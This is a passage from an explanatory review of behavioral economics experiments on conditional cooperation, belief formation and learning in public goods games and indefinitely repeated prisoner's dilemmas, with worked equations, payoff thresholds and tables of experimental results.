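To connect the tables with repeated play, Fischbacher and Gächter had the same 140 people play ten ordinary rounds with random rematching. In each round, players guessed the average contribution of the other three and earned a small bonus if they were close. After each round, they learned their group's total contribution. People filled in the table before the ten rounds in three of the six sessions and after them in the other three.

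The guesses followed a simple equation:

expectation = 0.118 + 0.415 × others' last contribution + 0.569 × last expectation.

The two weights sum to almost 1, so a new expectation is roughly an average of the old one and what the others just did. A player who expected 10 tokens and saw the others give 5 would expect about 7.9 next time. Earlier rounds matter only through the old expectation. Substituting the equation into itself gives weights of 0.415 on the others' contributions in the last round, 0.24 in the round before and 0.13 in the round before that. When Fischbacher and Gächter added the others' older contributions to the equation directly, those contributions had very small and insignificant effects.

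If players match what they expect others to give, the last round may weigh so heavily because they use it to form that expectation. Someone estimating a fixed average should count every round equally, so the weight on the newest round should shrink as evidence accumulates. But the estimated weights were about the same in the first five rounds as in the last five. A constant weight makes more sense if players think that behavior in the room is changing, which it was.

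For the second link, Fischbacher and Gächter looked up each player's expectation in that player's own table. If someone expected 10 tokens and the table said 5 for that case, the predicted contribution was 5. Actual contributions followed

contribution = −0.473 + 0.242 × predicted contribution + 0.666 × expectation.

If people followed their tables exactly, the weight on the table would be 1 and the weight on the expectation would be 0. Instead, the player in the example gives about 7.4 tokens, roughly halfway between the 5 in the table and the 10 that would match the expectation. Leaving out the 10% of people whose tables showed no clear pattern raises the weight on the table to 0.443 and lowers the weight on the expectation to 0.545, but people still gave more than they had said they would.

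The tables also predicted individuals' giving only moderately well. The correlation between the slope of a person's table and the slope of that person's actual giving on expectations was 0.39. Although 23% of people filled their tables with zeros, only 14% gave nothing in all ten rounds, so at least 9% gave something despite stating, before or after the rounds, that they never would. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that people may give extra to raise everyone's expectations, even when their partners change. That would be a strategic motive, separate from the wish to match.

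The two equations together yield a reaction function. With the average table, giving is about 0.77 times the expectation, minus 0.24. A player's last contribution then reveals what the player expected last time, so it can stand in for the old expectation, which gives

x(t+1) = −0.01 + 0.57·x(t) + 0.32·y(t).

The other-lag coefficient is the product of the two links, 0.415 × 0.77. The own-lag coefficient is the share of the old expectation that survives. If the matching view is right, a large own-lag coefficient can therefore come from slowly changing expectations, without any habit of repeating one's own choices. (Real choices also vary for other reasons, which makes the last contribution a blurred sign of the last expectation, so a regression on contributions alone would probably find a smaller own-lag coefficient.)

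### Why giving declines without free riders

Suppose four people each want to give 80% of what the others give, and each expects the others to repeat their last contributions. They all start at 10 tokens. In the next round each gives 8, expecting the others to give 10 again. Since all four have cut back, each then gives 6.4, and after that 5.1. Contributions keep falling, even though nobody wants to give nothing, because each person wants to give a little less than the others and they cannot all do so.

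If everyone gives 80% of the average they saw the others give in the previous round, the group's average falls by a fifth each round, however unequal the contributions are. This is because each person's contribution has a weight of one third in the average that each of the other three sees, so the mean of those averages equals the group's average.

Slower expectations delay the decline but don't stop it. The right-hand column below assumes that players move their expectations only 40% of the way towards what the others just gave, which is close to the estimated rate:

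| Round | Players expect a repeat of the last round | Expectations move 40% of the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 4.7 |

Free riders can produce the same decline. If a fifth of the people in a session give nothing and the rest exactly match what they saw, the session's average also falls by about a fifth each round. A researcher therefore can't tell from the averages alone whether everyone gives slightly less than they saw or the group is a mix of free riders and exact matchers.

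Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to separate the possible causes. They replaced each participant with a rule but kept the actual groups and first-round choices. When the simulated players matched their expectations exactly, giving stayed close to its starting level of 8 tokens, even when their expectations followed the estimated equation. People were therefore not becoming more pessimistic of their own accord. When the simulated players used the participants' actual tables and the estimated weights, giving fell much as it had in the laboratory. A regression of actual on simulated contributions had a slope of 1.002 and a constant of −0.036. This fit is a weaker test than it looks, because the weights were estimated from the same ten rounds. When the simulated players expected an exact repeat of the last round, giving fell much too fast.

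They then gave every simulated player the average table. The decline hardly changed until the last few rounds, when simulated contributions levelled off while real ones kept falling. They conclude that differences between people matter surprisingly little, and that giving would decline even if everyone were an imperfect conditional cooperator. The conclusion is right, but the simulation supports it only weakly, because the average table includes the free riders' zeros. Using that table spreads their free riding over everyone instead of removing it. The conditional cooperators' own tables are better evidence, since the great majority of their entries are at or below an exact match.

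Matching may also be lopsided, with people who gave more than their groupmates tending to cut back while those who gave less stay where they are. In *On the Dynamics of Contributions and Beliefs in Repeated Public Good Games*, Smith (2014) started from earlier evidence of this pattern and found that a group's average fell more after rounds in which its members had given very different amounts. If everyone adjusted to their groupmates' giving along the same straight line, the cuts and increases would cancel and the spread wouldn't affect the average. In his main data, from 64 people playing 20 rounds in fixed groups, each extra unit of standard deviation in giving went with a fall of 0.14 units in the average. He found a relationship in the same direction in data from four other experiments. But the relationship explains only 2% of the variation in the main data, and some of it may be mechanical,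 since a group in which everyone already gives nothing has no spread and can't decline.

Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and Smith (2017) offer a related explanation, in which conditional cooperators begin with different beliefs about how much others will give. The average contribution would fall if disappointed optimists cut back by more than pleasantly surprised pessimists increased, but not if both groups adjusted equally.

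### Whether expectations cause giving

In Fischbacher and Gächter's sessions, expectations fell along with contributions. They model the expectation as settled before the player decides what to give. But a person who cares about social norms may both give more and expect more of others. People may also decide what to give first and then assume that others will give a similar amount.

Smith used a Granger causality test to check whether changes in expectations precede changes in giving, or the reverse. The test measures whether past values of one variable help predict another, once the other's own past values are taken into account. Smith also controlled for the others' last contributions and the round number. Last round's expectation did not help predict giving (the coefficient was 0.00), and last round's giving did not significantly help predict expectations (0.04). Smith concludes that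 giving and expectations decline together and that neither leads the other.

This is little evidence against the matching view. On that view, people respond to their current expectation, and last round's expectation matters only to the extent that it persists. In Smith's estimates, about 0.17 of an expectation carried over to the next round, and each additional unit of expectation raised giving by 0.39. The coefficient on last round's expectation should therefore have been about 0.07. His standard error was 0.09, so the test was unlikely to detect an effect that small.

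The 0.39 estimate matters more. An ordinary regression on the same data gives 0.77, about twice as much. To get closer to a causal effect, Smith used only the part of each expectation that he could predict from the player's previous expectation and the others' last contributions. A simpler version uses the others' contributions alone. When the others gave one more unit, a player's expectation rose by 0.54 and the player's giving rose by 0.22. If giving rose only because the expectation did, each unit of expectation added 0.22 / 0.54, or about 0.41, to giving.

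Under the rival explanations, players give more after a generous round because they reward what others did or repeat choices that paid well, without forecasting what others will give. Smith's method attributes all of this increase to expectations. He found that his two predictors gave compatible answers, but both could be biased in the same direction.

Smith also estimated projection, the tendency of people's own giving to shape what they expect of others. Giving one more lab dollar raised the amount a player expected from others by 0.15 lab dollars. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, although an ordinary regression gives a similar and much more precise 0.18. If projection is real, it accounts for some of the link that Fischbacher and Gächter found between expectations and giving, and their weight of 0.666 on expectations probably overstates how much expectations affect giving.

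A more direct test is to change people's expectations and see whether their giving changes too. *Explaining Conditional Cooperation in Repeated Public Goods Games* (Healy and Nielsen, 2017) reports an experiment in which people played ten rounds in groups of three, with new groups every round and a choice of contributing $0, $5 or $10. After choosing, some players saw what people in earlier sessions had contributed, which should change what they expected others to give. Others saw what those earlier players had expected, which should change what they thought others expected and so matter to anyone who would feel guilty about disappointing them. A control group saw no past data. Players could then revise their contributions.

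Both kinds of information shifted the beliefs they were meant to shift, but giving changed very little. Changing what players expected others to give had an effect of 0.050, with a standard error just as large. Changing what they thought others expected of them had an effect of 0.097, about twice its standard error. Healy and Nielsen conclude that contributions follow beliefs. Their results support this for the second kind of belief, but are consistent with no effect for the first, which is the one the matching view depends on. The results also don't show that guilt matters more than matching, because the difference between the two coefficients is smaller than its margin of error.

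The experiment does not rule out matching either. Beliefs moved only about a third as much as the information justified, so the effect of a one-dollar change in expectation could be around 0.15, with a margin of error from just below zero to about 0.4. People who have just made a choice may also be reluctant to revise it. Still, the result adds to the evidence that the simple association between expectations and giving overstates the causal effect. The contribution tables are firmer evidence of how people respond to contributions they can take as known, but people may give less weight to a forecast.

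### Whether conditional cooperators stay conditional cooperators

The account of decline also assumes that people's willingness to match stays the same while their expectations fall. Fischbacher and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly. They asked their participants to fill in the table again, hypothetically, after the experiment and got almost identical answers.

Andreozzi and colleagues had 134 students in Trento play ten rounds of a two-player game, each time with a randomly drawn partner. Each player had 100 tokens and could send 0, 50 or 100 to the other, who received three times the amount. The second player moved after seeing the first player's transfer. In every round, before learning their role, all players stated what they would send as first player and how they would answer each possible transfer as second player.

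Since the second player answers a known transfer, gloomier forecasts of what others will send shouldn't change the answer. Someone with a fixed wish to match would still return 100 for 100 in the tenth round. Many people didn't. The table shows how many were still using their first-round type of strategy more often than any other in the last five rounds:

| Type of strategy in round 1 | People | Still the most frequent in rounds 6–10 |
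| --- | --- | --- |
| Never send anything | 35 | 77% |
| Match exactly | 54 | 30% |
| Match imperfectly | 33 | 48% |
| Send most in answer to a middling transfer | 10 | 30% |

Many players who began by matching ended up sending nothing, regardless of what the first player did, and hardly anyone switched the other way. The odds that a player used a conditionally cooperative strategy fell by about 21% per round. When Andreozzi and colleagues accounted for players' beliefs, the odds still fell by about 16% per round.

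So falling expectations were at most part of the story in this experiment. If the same thing happens in public goods games, some of the decline that Fischbacher and Gächter attribute to fixed but imperfect matching comes from people who stop matching. Andreozzi and colleagues think the likeliest cause is that selfish players gradually discover that reciprocating a stranger's transfer earns them nothing. (Other critics go further and attribute much conditional cooperation to confusion about the game.)

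One answer from defenders of the matching view is that conditional cooperators respond to other people's strategies as well as their actions, and stop being generous when they learn that some players would keep everything even after a generous transfer. Consistent with this, players who expected others to return a large transfer were more likely to be conditional cooperators, but projection, in which players assume that others would act as they do, would produce the same correlation. Andreozzi and colleagues tested the idea by showing first players their partner's full strategy in half of the sessions. If learning others' strategies caused the decline in conditional cooperation, the decline should have been faster in those sessions. It was about as fast as in the others, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large difference.

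Another answer comes from Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, in which people who filled in the table after ten rounds of play gave much the same responses as those who filled it in before. Ordinary play had apparently not reduced people's willingness to match. Andreozzi and colleagues reply that each person completed the table only once, so they had no chance to learn from the consequences of their responses.

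*Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier studies that retested the same people, with mixed results. Volk and colleagues measured people three times over five months. Half chose the same strategy each time, and most of these were conditional cooperators. When Muller and colleagues asked for strategies in five successive games, only 37% of people never changed, but 69% of those who had conditionally cooperated in any of the first four games did so again in the fifth. Brosig and colleagues ran a game similar to Andreozzi's three times within three months and saw conditional cooperation diminish. The proportions of each type therefore seem more stable than individual people's strategies.

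Defenders of this view can also drop the assumption that preferences are fixed and keep the rest. People may match what they expect at every stage, but less closely as they gain experience. Fischbacher and Gächter's own estimates are weak evidence for this. Between the first and the second five rounds, the weight on expectations fell from 0.582 to 0.376, while the weight on the tables rose from 0.385 to 0.614. For a player with the average table, expecting one more token therefore raised giving by about 0.75 tokens in the early rounds and 0.64 in the later ones. A reaction function estimated from all ten rounds would average over this change in slope, and part of the decline in giving would come from the change.

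## The view that players react in order to keep cooperation going

A player who has no wish to match a partner's choices can still have a selfish reason to react to them if the two will probably play another round together. By cooperating only with a partner who cooperates, the player makes cooperation more profitable for the partner than defection in the long run. On this view, players keep cooperating after cc because continued cooperation is worth more to them than a single gain from cheating, and they defect after cd because a partner who could cheat without consequences would keep doing it.

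The punishment matters as much as the reward, because someone who cooperates whatever happens gives a selfish partner no reason to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore argue that a rise in cooperation with δ isn't enough to support the theory. If people cooperated more in longer matches but never punished a defection, their behavior would still contradict it.

### When cooperation pays

Suppose the partner plays Grim. On the common payoff scale, a player who also cooperates earns 1 in this round and 1 in every later round that takes place. The next round takes place with probability δ, the one after it with probability δ², and so on, so the expected total is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns 1 + g now and 0 from then on. Cooperating is at least as good if

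1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, or equivalently δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

The comparison is the same in every later round because the expected number of remaining rounds doesn't depend on how long the match has lasted. The threat is also credible, because once someone has defected, both Grim players defect for good and neither gains by cooperating alone. Since no punishment is harsher than Grim's, no other strategy can sustain mutual cooperation when δ is below this threshold.

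The threshold doesn't involve l, the loss from cooperating with a defector, because the player is certain that the partner plays Grim. Now suppose the partner is equally likely to play Grim or Always Defect. Against Always Defect, a Grim player loses l in the first round and earns 0 afterwards. Grim is at least as good a choice as Always Defect if

½ · 1/(1 − δ) − ½ · l ≥ ½ · (1 + g), or equivalently δ ≥ (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

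Game theorists then call cooperation risk dominant. This second threshold is always higher than the first. Replacing Grim with tit-for-tat doesn't change the second threshold, because the two strategies play the same way against Always Defect and against each other. The even odds are a convention borrowed from simpler games, not an estimate of what players believe.

Gill and Rosokha gave 50 points to a lone defector, 12 to a lone cooperator and 25 to each player when both defected. When both cooperated, each received R, which was 32, 40 or 48 points depending on the group. With δ = 0.75, a match lasts four rounds on average, so two Grim players can expect 4R points each. An Always Defect player can expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 points against a Grim player and 100 against another Always Defect player. A Grim player can expect 12 + 3 × 25 = 87 points against an Always Defect player.

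| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g | 2.57 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| l | 1.86 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Lowest δ at which Grim sustains cooperation | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Lowest δ at which Grim is the safer choice | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Points from Grim if the partner plays Grim | 128 | 160 | 192 |
| Points from Always Defect if the partner plays Grim | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Points from Grim at even odds | 107.5 | 123.5 | 139.5 |
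| Points from Always Defect at even odds | 112.5 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| Chance of a Grim partner needed to make Grim worthwhile | 81% | 27% | 16% |

At R = 32, cooperation is an equilibrium but risky. Choosing Grim over Always Defect gains 3 points if the partner plays Grim and loses 13 if the partner always defects, so Grim has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of a Grim partner is above 13/16. At R = 48, the possible gain is 67 points and the possible loss is still 13.

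### Why tit-for-tat's threat is not credible

Tit-for-tat also punishes defection, but a selfish player would usually prefer not to carry out the punishment. Suppose two players use tit-for-tat, with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, and one of them defects once. In the next round the other player defects in response, while the first copies that player's earlier cooperation. They then keep taking turns defecting, and the player who punished earns 50, 12, 50, 12 and so on, for an expected total of about 135 points. Overlooking the defection would restore mutual cooperation at once, for an expected total of 160.

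At R = 32, mutual cooperation is worth only 128, so the player gains by punishing. But defecting on a partner who has done nothing wrong leads to the same sequence of 50, 12, 50, 12, so the player would gain by doing that too. Tit-for-tat is therefore subgame perfect only if mutual cooperation and taking turns defecting are worth exactly the same, the coincidence that Kalai, Samet and Stanford identified.

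Grim avoids the problem because it also reacts to the player's own defections. While one Grim player punishes, the other is also defecting, so forgiving would only lower the punisher's payoff. Players who enforce cooperation with fully credible threats of this kind should therefore defect after dc as well as after cd. Tit-for-tat can still be a Nash equilibrium, as it is at R = 40, because when both players always cooperate, nobody has to carry out the threat.

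### Whether cooperation follows the thresholds

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested the thresholds with 266 New York University students and the same three sets of payoffs. The continuation probability was 0.5 in some sessions and 0.75 in others. Each student played between 23 and 77 matches and was randomly re-paired after each one. The last two columns show how many cooperated in the first round of a match.

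| δ | R | Cooperation is an equilibrium | Cooperation is the safer choice | First match | All matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 32 | No | No | 34% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | Yes | No | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | Yes | Yes | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | Yes | No | 34% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | Yes | Yes | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | Yes | Yes | 57% | 85% |

In the first match, a higher δ, which makes a match likely to last longer, didn't increase cooperation, and at R = 40 fewer people cooperated when δ was higher. The expected pattern emerged with experience. Between matches that began within the first ten rounds of the session and those that began about 100 rounds later, first-round cooperation fell from 29% to 6% where cooperation was not an equilibrium, and from 31% to 22% where it was an equilibrium but not the safer choice. First-round cooperation rose from 47% to 71% where cooperation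 was both an equilibrium and the safer choice.

Meeting the second threshold didn't guarantee cooperation, however. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was the safer choice, fewer people cooperated in the last match than in the first. The treatment with R = 48 and δ = 0.75 was the only one in which every session reached a high level of cooperation.

The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette finds the same pattern across 15 experiments:

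| First-round cooperation | Match 1 | Match 7 | Match 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| An equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Not the safer choice | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| The safer choice | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Players' lack of experience also explains why the future seemed to matter little in early experiments. In the first experiments with random endings, which Roth and Murnighan ran in the 1970s, people played a single match for each value of δ. Raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased first-round cooperation only from 19% to 36%. For the same payoffs, estimates from the newer data predict a rise from 49% to 62% in the first match, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

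Even among games where cooperation is the safer choice, how often players cooperate depends on how sure of their partner they need to be. In one of the survey's treatments, with δ = 0.875 and g and l both equal to 1/3, Grim is worthwhile if the chance of a Grim partner is at least 5%, and 86% of players began the seventh match by cooperating. In another, with the same δ but g = 0.5 and l = 3.5, the chance must be at least 35%, and only about a third did, though this treatment had just 20 players. Since l has no effect on whether cooperation is an equilibrium, its effect on behavior is evidence that players worry about who they are facing.

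Players also seem to revise their estimate of how others will behave. In the survey data, players whose last partner had begun by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next match, almost always with someone else. They were also 6 points more likely to do so if their previous match had lasted ten rounds longer. The effect of the partner's choice makes sense if players are learning how common cooperative strategies are. The effect of match length is harder to explain as careful planning, because players knew δ, and when Dal Bó asked people in an earlier experiment how long a match would last, more than half gave the exact average. Dal Bó and Fréchette acknowledge that many psychological processes could produce the effect of past partners.

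They also fitted a model to each student in which people choose between Always Defect and tit-for-tat based on what they have come to expect. Simulated sessions using these estimates came within about 5 percentage points of the real cooperation rates on average, partly because the estimates came from those same sessions. Run for 1,000 matches, the model predicts almost full cooperation with R = 48 and δ = 0.75, but only about 40% with R = 48 and δ = 0.5, although cooperation is the safer choice in both.

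Evidence about motives fits the view too. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that Dreber and colleagues compared cooperation with how much the same people gave away in a dictator game, where one person simply divides a sum of money. Generous people cooperated more where cooperation was not an equilibrium, but no more than others where it was. Asked why they cooperated, most players in that study chose earning the most points in the long run. (Players who can make their choice depend on whether the round is the last also cooperate much less in it.)

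But selfish planning leaves large differences between people unexplained. In the survey data, people who cooperated in the first round of a session were 29 percentage points more likely to start later matches by cooperating, with the payoffs and the last partner's behavior held constant. Risk aversion, gender and economics training don't reliably explain this difference. In an experiment by Embrey and colleagues, players could talk before choosing. Once the analysis accounted for whether a pair had agreed to cooperate, a player's first choice no longer predicted later cooperation, so the lasting difference may lie in how people handle uncertainty about a partner.

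### Which strategies players use

All of this concerns how players begin a match. The plan itself is a strategy, and in an experiment published in 2019 Dal Bó and Fréchette asked people to state theirs. The payoffs were equivalent to R = 32 or R = 48. The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette gives the shares, with the remainder going to a wide range of other strategies:

| R | δ | Always Defect | Grim | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat, but defecting first | Always cooperate |
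| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.5 | 53% | 6% | 5% | 14% | 0% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 47% | 10% | 10% | 12% | 2% |
| 32 | 0.9 | 14% | 17% | 39% | 7% | 2% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 22% | 6% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 25% | 36% | 19% | 3% | 3% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 12% | 35% | 30% | 0% | 8% |

For R = 32, cooperation first becomes an equilibrium at δ = 0.72 and becomes the safer choice at δ = 0.82. The share of players choosing Always Defect hardly changed as δ passed 0.72, but fell from 47% to 14% as it passed 0.82. Hardly anyone chose to cooperate unconditionally, which supports the idea that players use the threat of punishment. But many chose tit-for-tat, whose threat isn't credible, so they were not working out every consequence of their plan.

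Estimates from ordinary play point to the same three strategies, but their shares are less certain. For the treatment with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, Dal Bó and Fréchette used six candidate strategies and attributed 27% of play to Grim and 30% to always cooperating. Fudenberg and colleagues re-estimated the same data with 11 candidates and got 4% for Grim and 0% for always cooperating. In the re-estimate, Always Defect and tit-for-tat together accounted for only about a third of play, and more than half went to strategies other than the five in the table above.

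Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey includes a check that doesn't involve estimation. In 84% of matches after the fourth that lasted more than one round, one of those five strategies fits every choice a player made. They use this result to argue against Breitmoser's claim that most people choose partly at random after the first round. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because short matches give players little chance to depart from all five strategies. In a two-round match, they can do so only by defecting after cc or cooperating after dd. The five strategies still account for most play in longer matches, but long runs of mutual cooperation fit three of them equally well.

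Players' responses to the previous round only partly fit the view that they enforce cooperation. In ordinary play, Romero and Rosokha's participants mostly cooperated after cc and defected after dd, as both Grim and tit-for-tat require. They cooperated almost half the time after dc, when Grim requires defection and tit-for-tat requires cooperation. But they also cooperated about a third of the time after cd, when both strategies require defection. Some of them may have been using lenient strategies that allow a partner one lapse, which can make sense if the partner might return to cooperation. The averages can't distinguish such a plan from reluctance to punish or from error.

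### What players expect their partners to do

If players follow a plan, they should expect their choices to affect what the partner does next. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) had 302 people state in each round how likely their partner was to cooperate, with a possible bonus for accuracy. The questions began after four matches so that they wouldn't influence how people first approached the game. One group played matches of exactly eight rounds. The other played with δ = 0.875, well above both thresholds for these payoffs (0.50 and 0.71).

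Over the first eight rounds of the open-ended matches, players' average expectations were within two percentage points of actual cooperation. In the first round, however, they expected 11 points less cooperation than occurred. When a cooperator met a defector in that round, the cooperator's expectation for the second round fell by more than 40 points on average.

After dc, players became about as pessimistic about their partner's next move as they did after cd, even though the partner had just cooperated. A player who forecasts from the partner's last move alone should expect cooperation again, so these players evidently expected retaliation, which the plan depends on and simple matching does not involve. In the open-ended game, players predicted how a partner would respond to their own defection much better than they predicted what a defector would do next. Their expectations fell in the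 correct third of the scale (unlikely, uncertain or likely to cooperate) 79% of the time after dc, but only 29% of the time after cd.

Players' expectations also depended on how much of the match was left. After seven rounds of unbroken cooperation, players put the chance of another cooperative choice above 95% in the open-ended game but below 60% when they knew the eighth round was the last. Since the history was the same in both cases, players were not just projecting the last round forward.

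Aoyagi and colleagues found that players reacted more strongly to their partners' choices as they gained experience. Over the session, the gap widened between how often players cooperated after a partner cooperated and how often they did so after a partner defected. In Fischbacher and Gächter's public goods game, where groups changed every round, players' response to the giving they expected from others weakened instead. The games differ in many ways, but players have reason to learn to enforce cooperation only when they keep the same partner.

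### How well players respond to what they believe

Players who expect cooperation are more likely to cooperate. In the open-ended game, 94% of those who put the chance of first-round cooperation above 50% cooperated, compared with 39% of those who put it below 50%. This pattern could also arise if players wanted to match the other player's choice. To tell whether players were serving their own interests, researchers need to know which strategies they expected and what each available strategy would have earned.

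Aoyagi and colleagues inferred the expected strategies from the round-by-round forecasts. People who used different strategies held different beliefs, and for most groups, their strategy was the best available given those beliefs, or close to it. The method assumes that people revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. It recovers one set of beliefs for all users of a given strategy, so it can't show how many individuals chose well.

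Gill and Rosokha (2022), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, measured beliefs about strategies directly. Students divided 100% among the ten available strategies according to how many others they thought would choose each. They did this in the first and twenty-fifth matches, each time after choosing their own strategy, and earned more for accurate answers. At R = 32, 68% of students started with a strategy that defects in the first round, compared with 30% at R = 48. Their beliefs about others shifted in the same direction but by less, so students facing the least favorable payoffs were too optimistic about each other.

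In the first match, 25.4% of students chose the strategy that earned the most given their own beliefs, compared with about 10% if they had chosen at random among ten strategies. Half of the students came within 3.15% of the best expected payoff, a cutoff that Gill and Rosokha picked so that exactly half would meet it. How strict this cutoff is depends on the payoffs. At R = 32, a student certain of meeting Grim would lose only 3 points out of 128 (2.3%) by choosing Always Defect, and so would count as responding well despite defecting when cooperating would have earned more. At R = 48, the student would lose 35% by making the same mistake.

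These students had practiced alone but had not yet played anyone else, so a quarter choosing perfectly is a respectable result. Beliefs became more accurate with experience, and a partner who opened with cooperation made students more likely to do the same in the next match. Students' initial optimism still predicted whether they opened with cooperation in later matches, even with their own first choice and their latest partner's behavior held constant. (People may state plans that differ somewhat from how they would play round by round.)

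A harder test removes the uncertainty about the partner. Aoyagi and colleagues cite an experiment by Duffy and colleagues in which people knew they were playing a robot programmed to use Grim, yet failed to respond optimally. So wrong beliefs about other people can't explain every departure from the best plan.

Players still hold different beliefs after many matches. Suppose one player uses Grim and another always cooperates. If they meet, they both cooperate until the match ends, and neither learns whether the other would have punished a defection. Aoyagi and colleagues think this is why different beliefs persist, along with the different strategies that suit them.

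### How deeply players reason about each other

In equilibrium, each player's plan is the best response to what the others actually do. A less demanding theory is that players respond to a rough guess about the others. In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best responds to level-0 players, and a level-2 player best responds to level-1 players. In October 2026, Gill and Rosokha used the beliefs and strategies from their experiment to classify each student. To count as level-1, a student had to expect the ten strategies to be about equally common and choose one that did well against that mixture. To count as level-2, a student had to expect others to use only strategies that a level-1 player might choose, and choose one that did well against those.

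Nobody fits such a description exactly, so the classification tolerates some error in both beliefs and choices. Too little tolerance excludes nearly everyone, while too much makes the two levels indistinguishable. Gill and Rosokha chose the tolerance that put the most students in exactly one level, which allowed errors that lose a player about 11 or 12% of the attainable payoff.

| | First match | 25th match |
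| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Compatible with both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

The shift from level 1 to level 2 also appeared under other tolerances. Among students who fitted just one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test were about 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. The absolute shares are less reliable because they depend on a tolerance chosen to make them large.

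Deeper reasoning doesn't always produce more cooperation. Gill and Rosokha assigned students who fitted both levels to whichever level matched their beliefs more closely. At R = 32, 76% of level-1 students in the first match chose a strategy that defects in the first round. Level-2 students largely anticipated this, and 84% of them chose Always Defect. At R = 48, a best response to random strategies is a lenient form of Grim that overlooks a first defection, and level-1 students mostly chose cooperative strategies. Level-2 students expected this, and none chose a strategy that defects in the first round. But their most common choice (36%) was to cooperate unconditionally, which gives a partner no reason to cooperate. A player who expects nearly everyone to be cooperative loses little by giving up the threat of punishment, even though cooperation among selfish players depends on someone keeping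 that threat.

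## The view that players repeat what paid and only seem to react to others

The third explanation is that players mainly watch their own earnings, whereas the first two assume that players care what others do. They start out unsure which choice pays best, then repeat choices that turned out well and drop those that turned out badly. A player earns more when others cooperate, so others' past choices help to predict what the player does next, even if the player never thinks about those choices.

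Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) call this the confused learners hypothesis in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*. Its supporters think that most people want to earn money for themselves but find laboratory games unfamiliar, so they need experience to work out how. Standard experiments show players both their own earnings and what their groupmates gave, and the two usually rise and fall together. The results therefore fit both this hypothesis and conditional cooperation, which is why some researchers have run experiments that hide earnings or use computerized groupmates.

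In the public goods game with four players and a return of 0.4, a player who raises their contribution from 5 tokens to 8 loses 1.8 on the increase. If the other three together give 6 tokens more than before, the player receives 2.4 from them and ends up 0.6 ahead. A player who credits this gain to their own increase will give more again, and will look like someone who returns generosity. If the others instead give 6 tokens less, the player ends up 4.2 behind and gives less, which looks like retaliation.

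This rule, called directional learning, doesn't always resemble conditional cooperation. If the player cut their contribution by 3 tokens while the others gave 6 more, the player's earnings would rise by 4.2. The cut would seem to have raised earnings, so the player would cut again even though the others had given more.

### The Bush–Mosteller rule

A different learning rule, which Bush and Mosteller published in 1955, reinforces the choice itself instead of the direction of change. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, applied it to the prisoner's dilemma. Each player has a probability p of cooperating and an aspiration level A, the earnings that the player regards as satisfactory. After a round that earned r, the player's satisfaction is

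s = tanh[β(r − A)].

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and β sets how sensitive the player is to earnings. The player is satisfied if s is positive and dissatisfied if it is negative. A satisfied player becomes more likely to repeat the last choice, and a dissatisfied player less likely. Writing |s| for the size of s, the new probability of cooperating is

- p + (1 − p)·|s| after satisfactory cooperation or unsatisfactory defection
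- p − p·|s| after unsatisfactory cooperation or satisfactory defection.

The factors 1 − p and p keep the result between 0 and 1. For a player with p = 0.6 and a stimulus of size 0.3, the four cases are:

| Last choice | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperated | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 | 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42 |
| Defected | 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 |

Others' choices enter the rule only through r. But their effect on r depends on what the player did, and this dependence can produce moody conditional cooperation.

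In Ezaki and colleagues' game, each player has four neighbors and makes one choice that applies to all of them. Mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 5 and a lone cooperator 0, and r is the average over the four neighbors. The table shows one update for a player who starts at p = 0.5, with A = 0.5 and β = 0.4:

| Neighbors who cooperated | Earnings after cooperating | New p | Earnings after defecting | New p |
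| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.03 |

Players earn more from either choice when their neighbors cooperate, so cooperative neighbors encourage cooperators to keep cooperating and defectors to keep defecting. Over a whole match, the decline in cooperation after defection should look flatter than it does here, because most players who have just defected already have a low probability of cooperating, which can't fall much further.

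### The experiments that found the moody pattern

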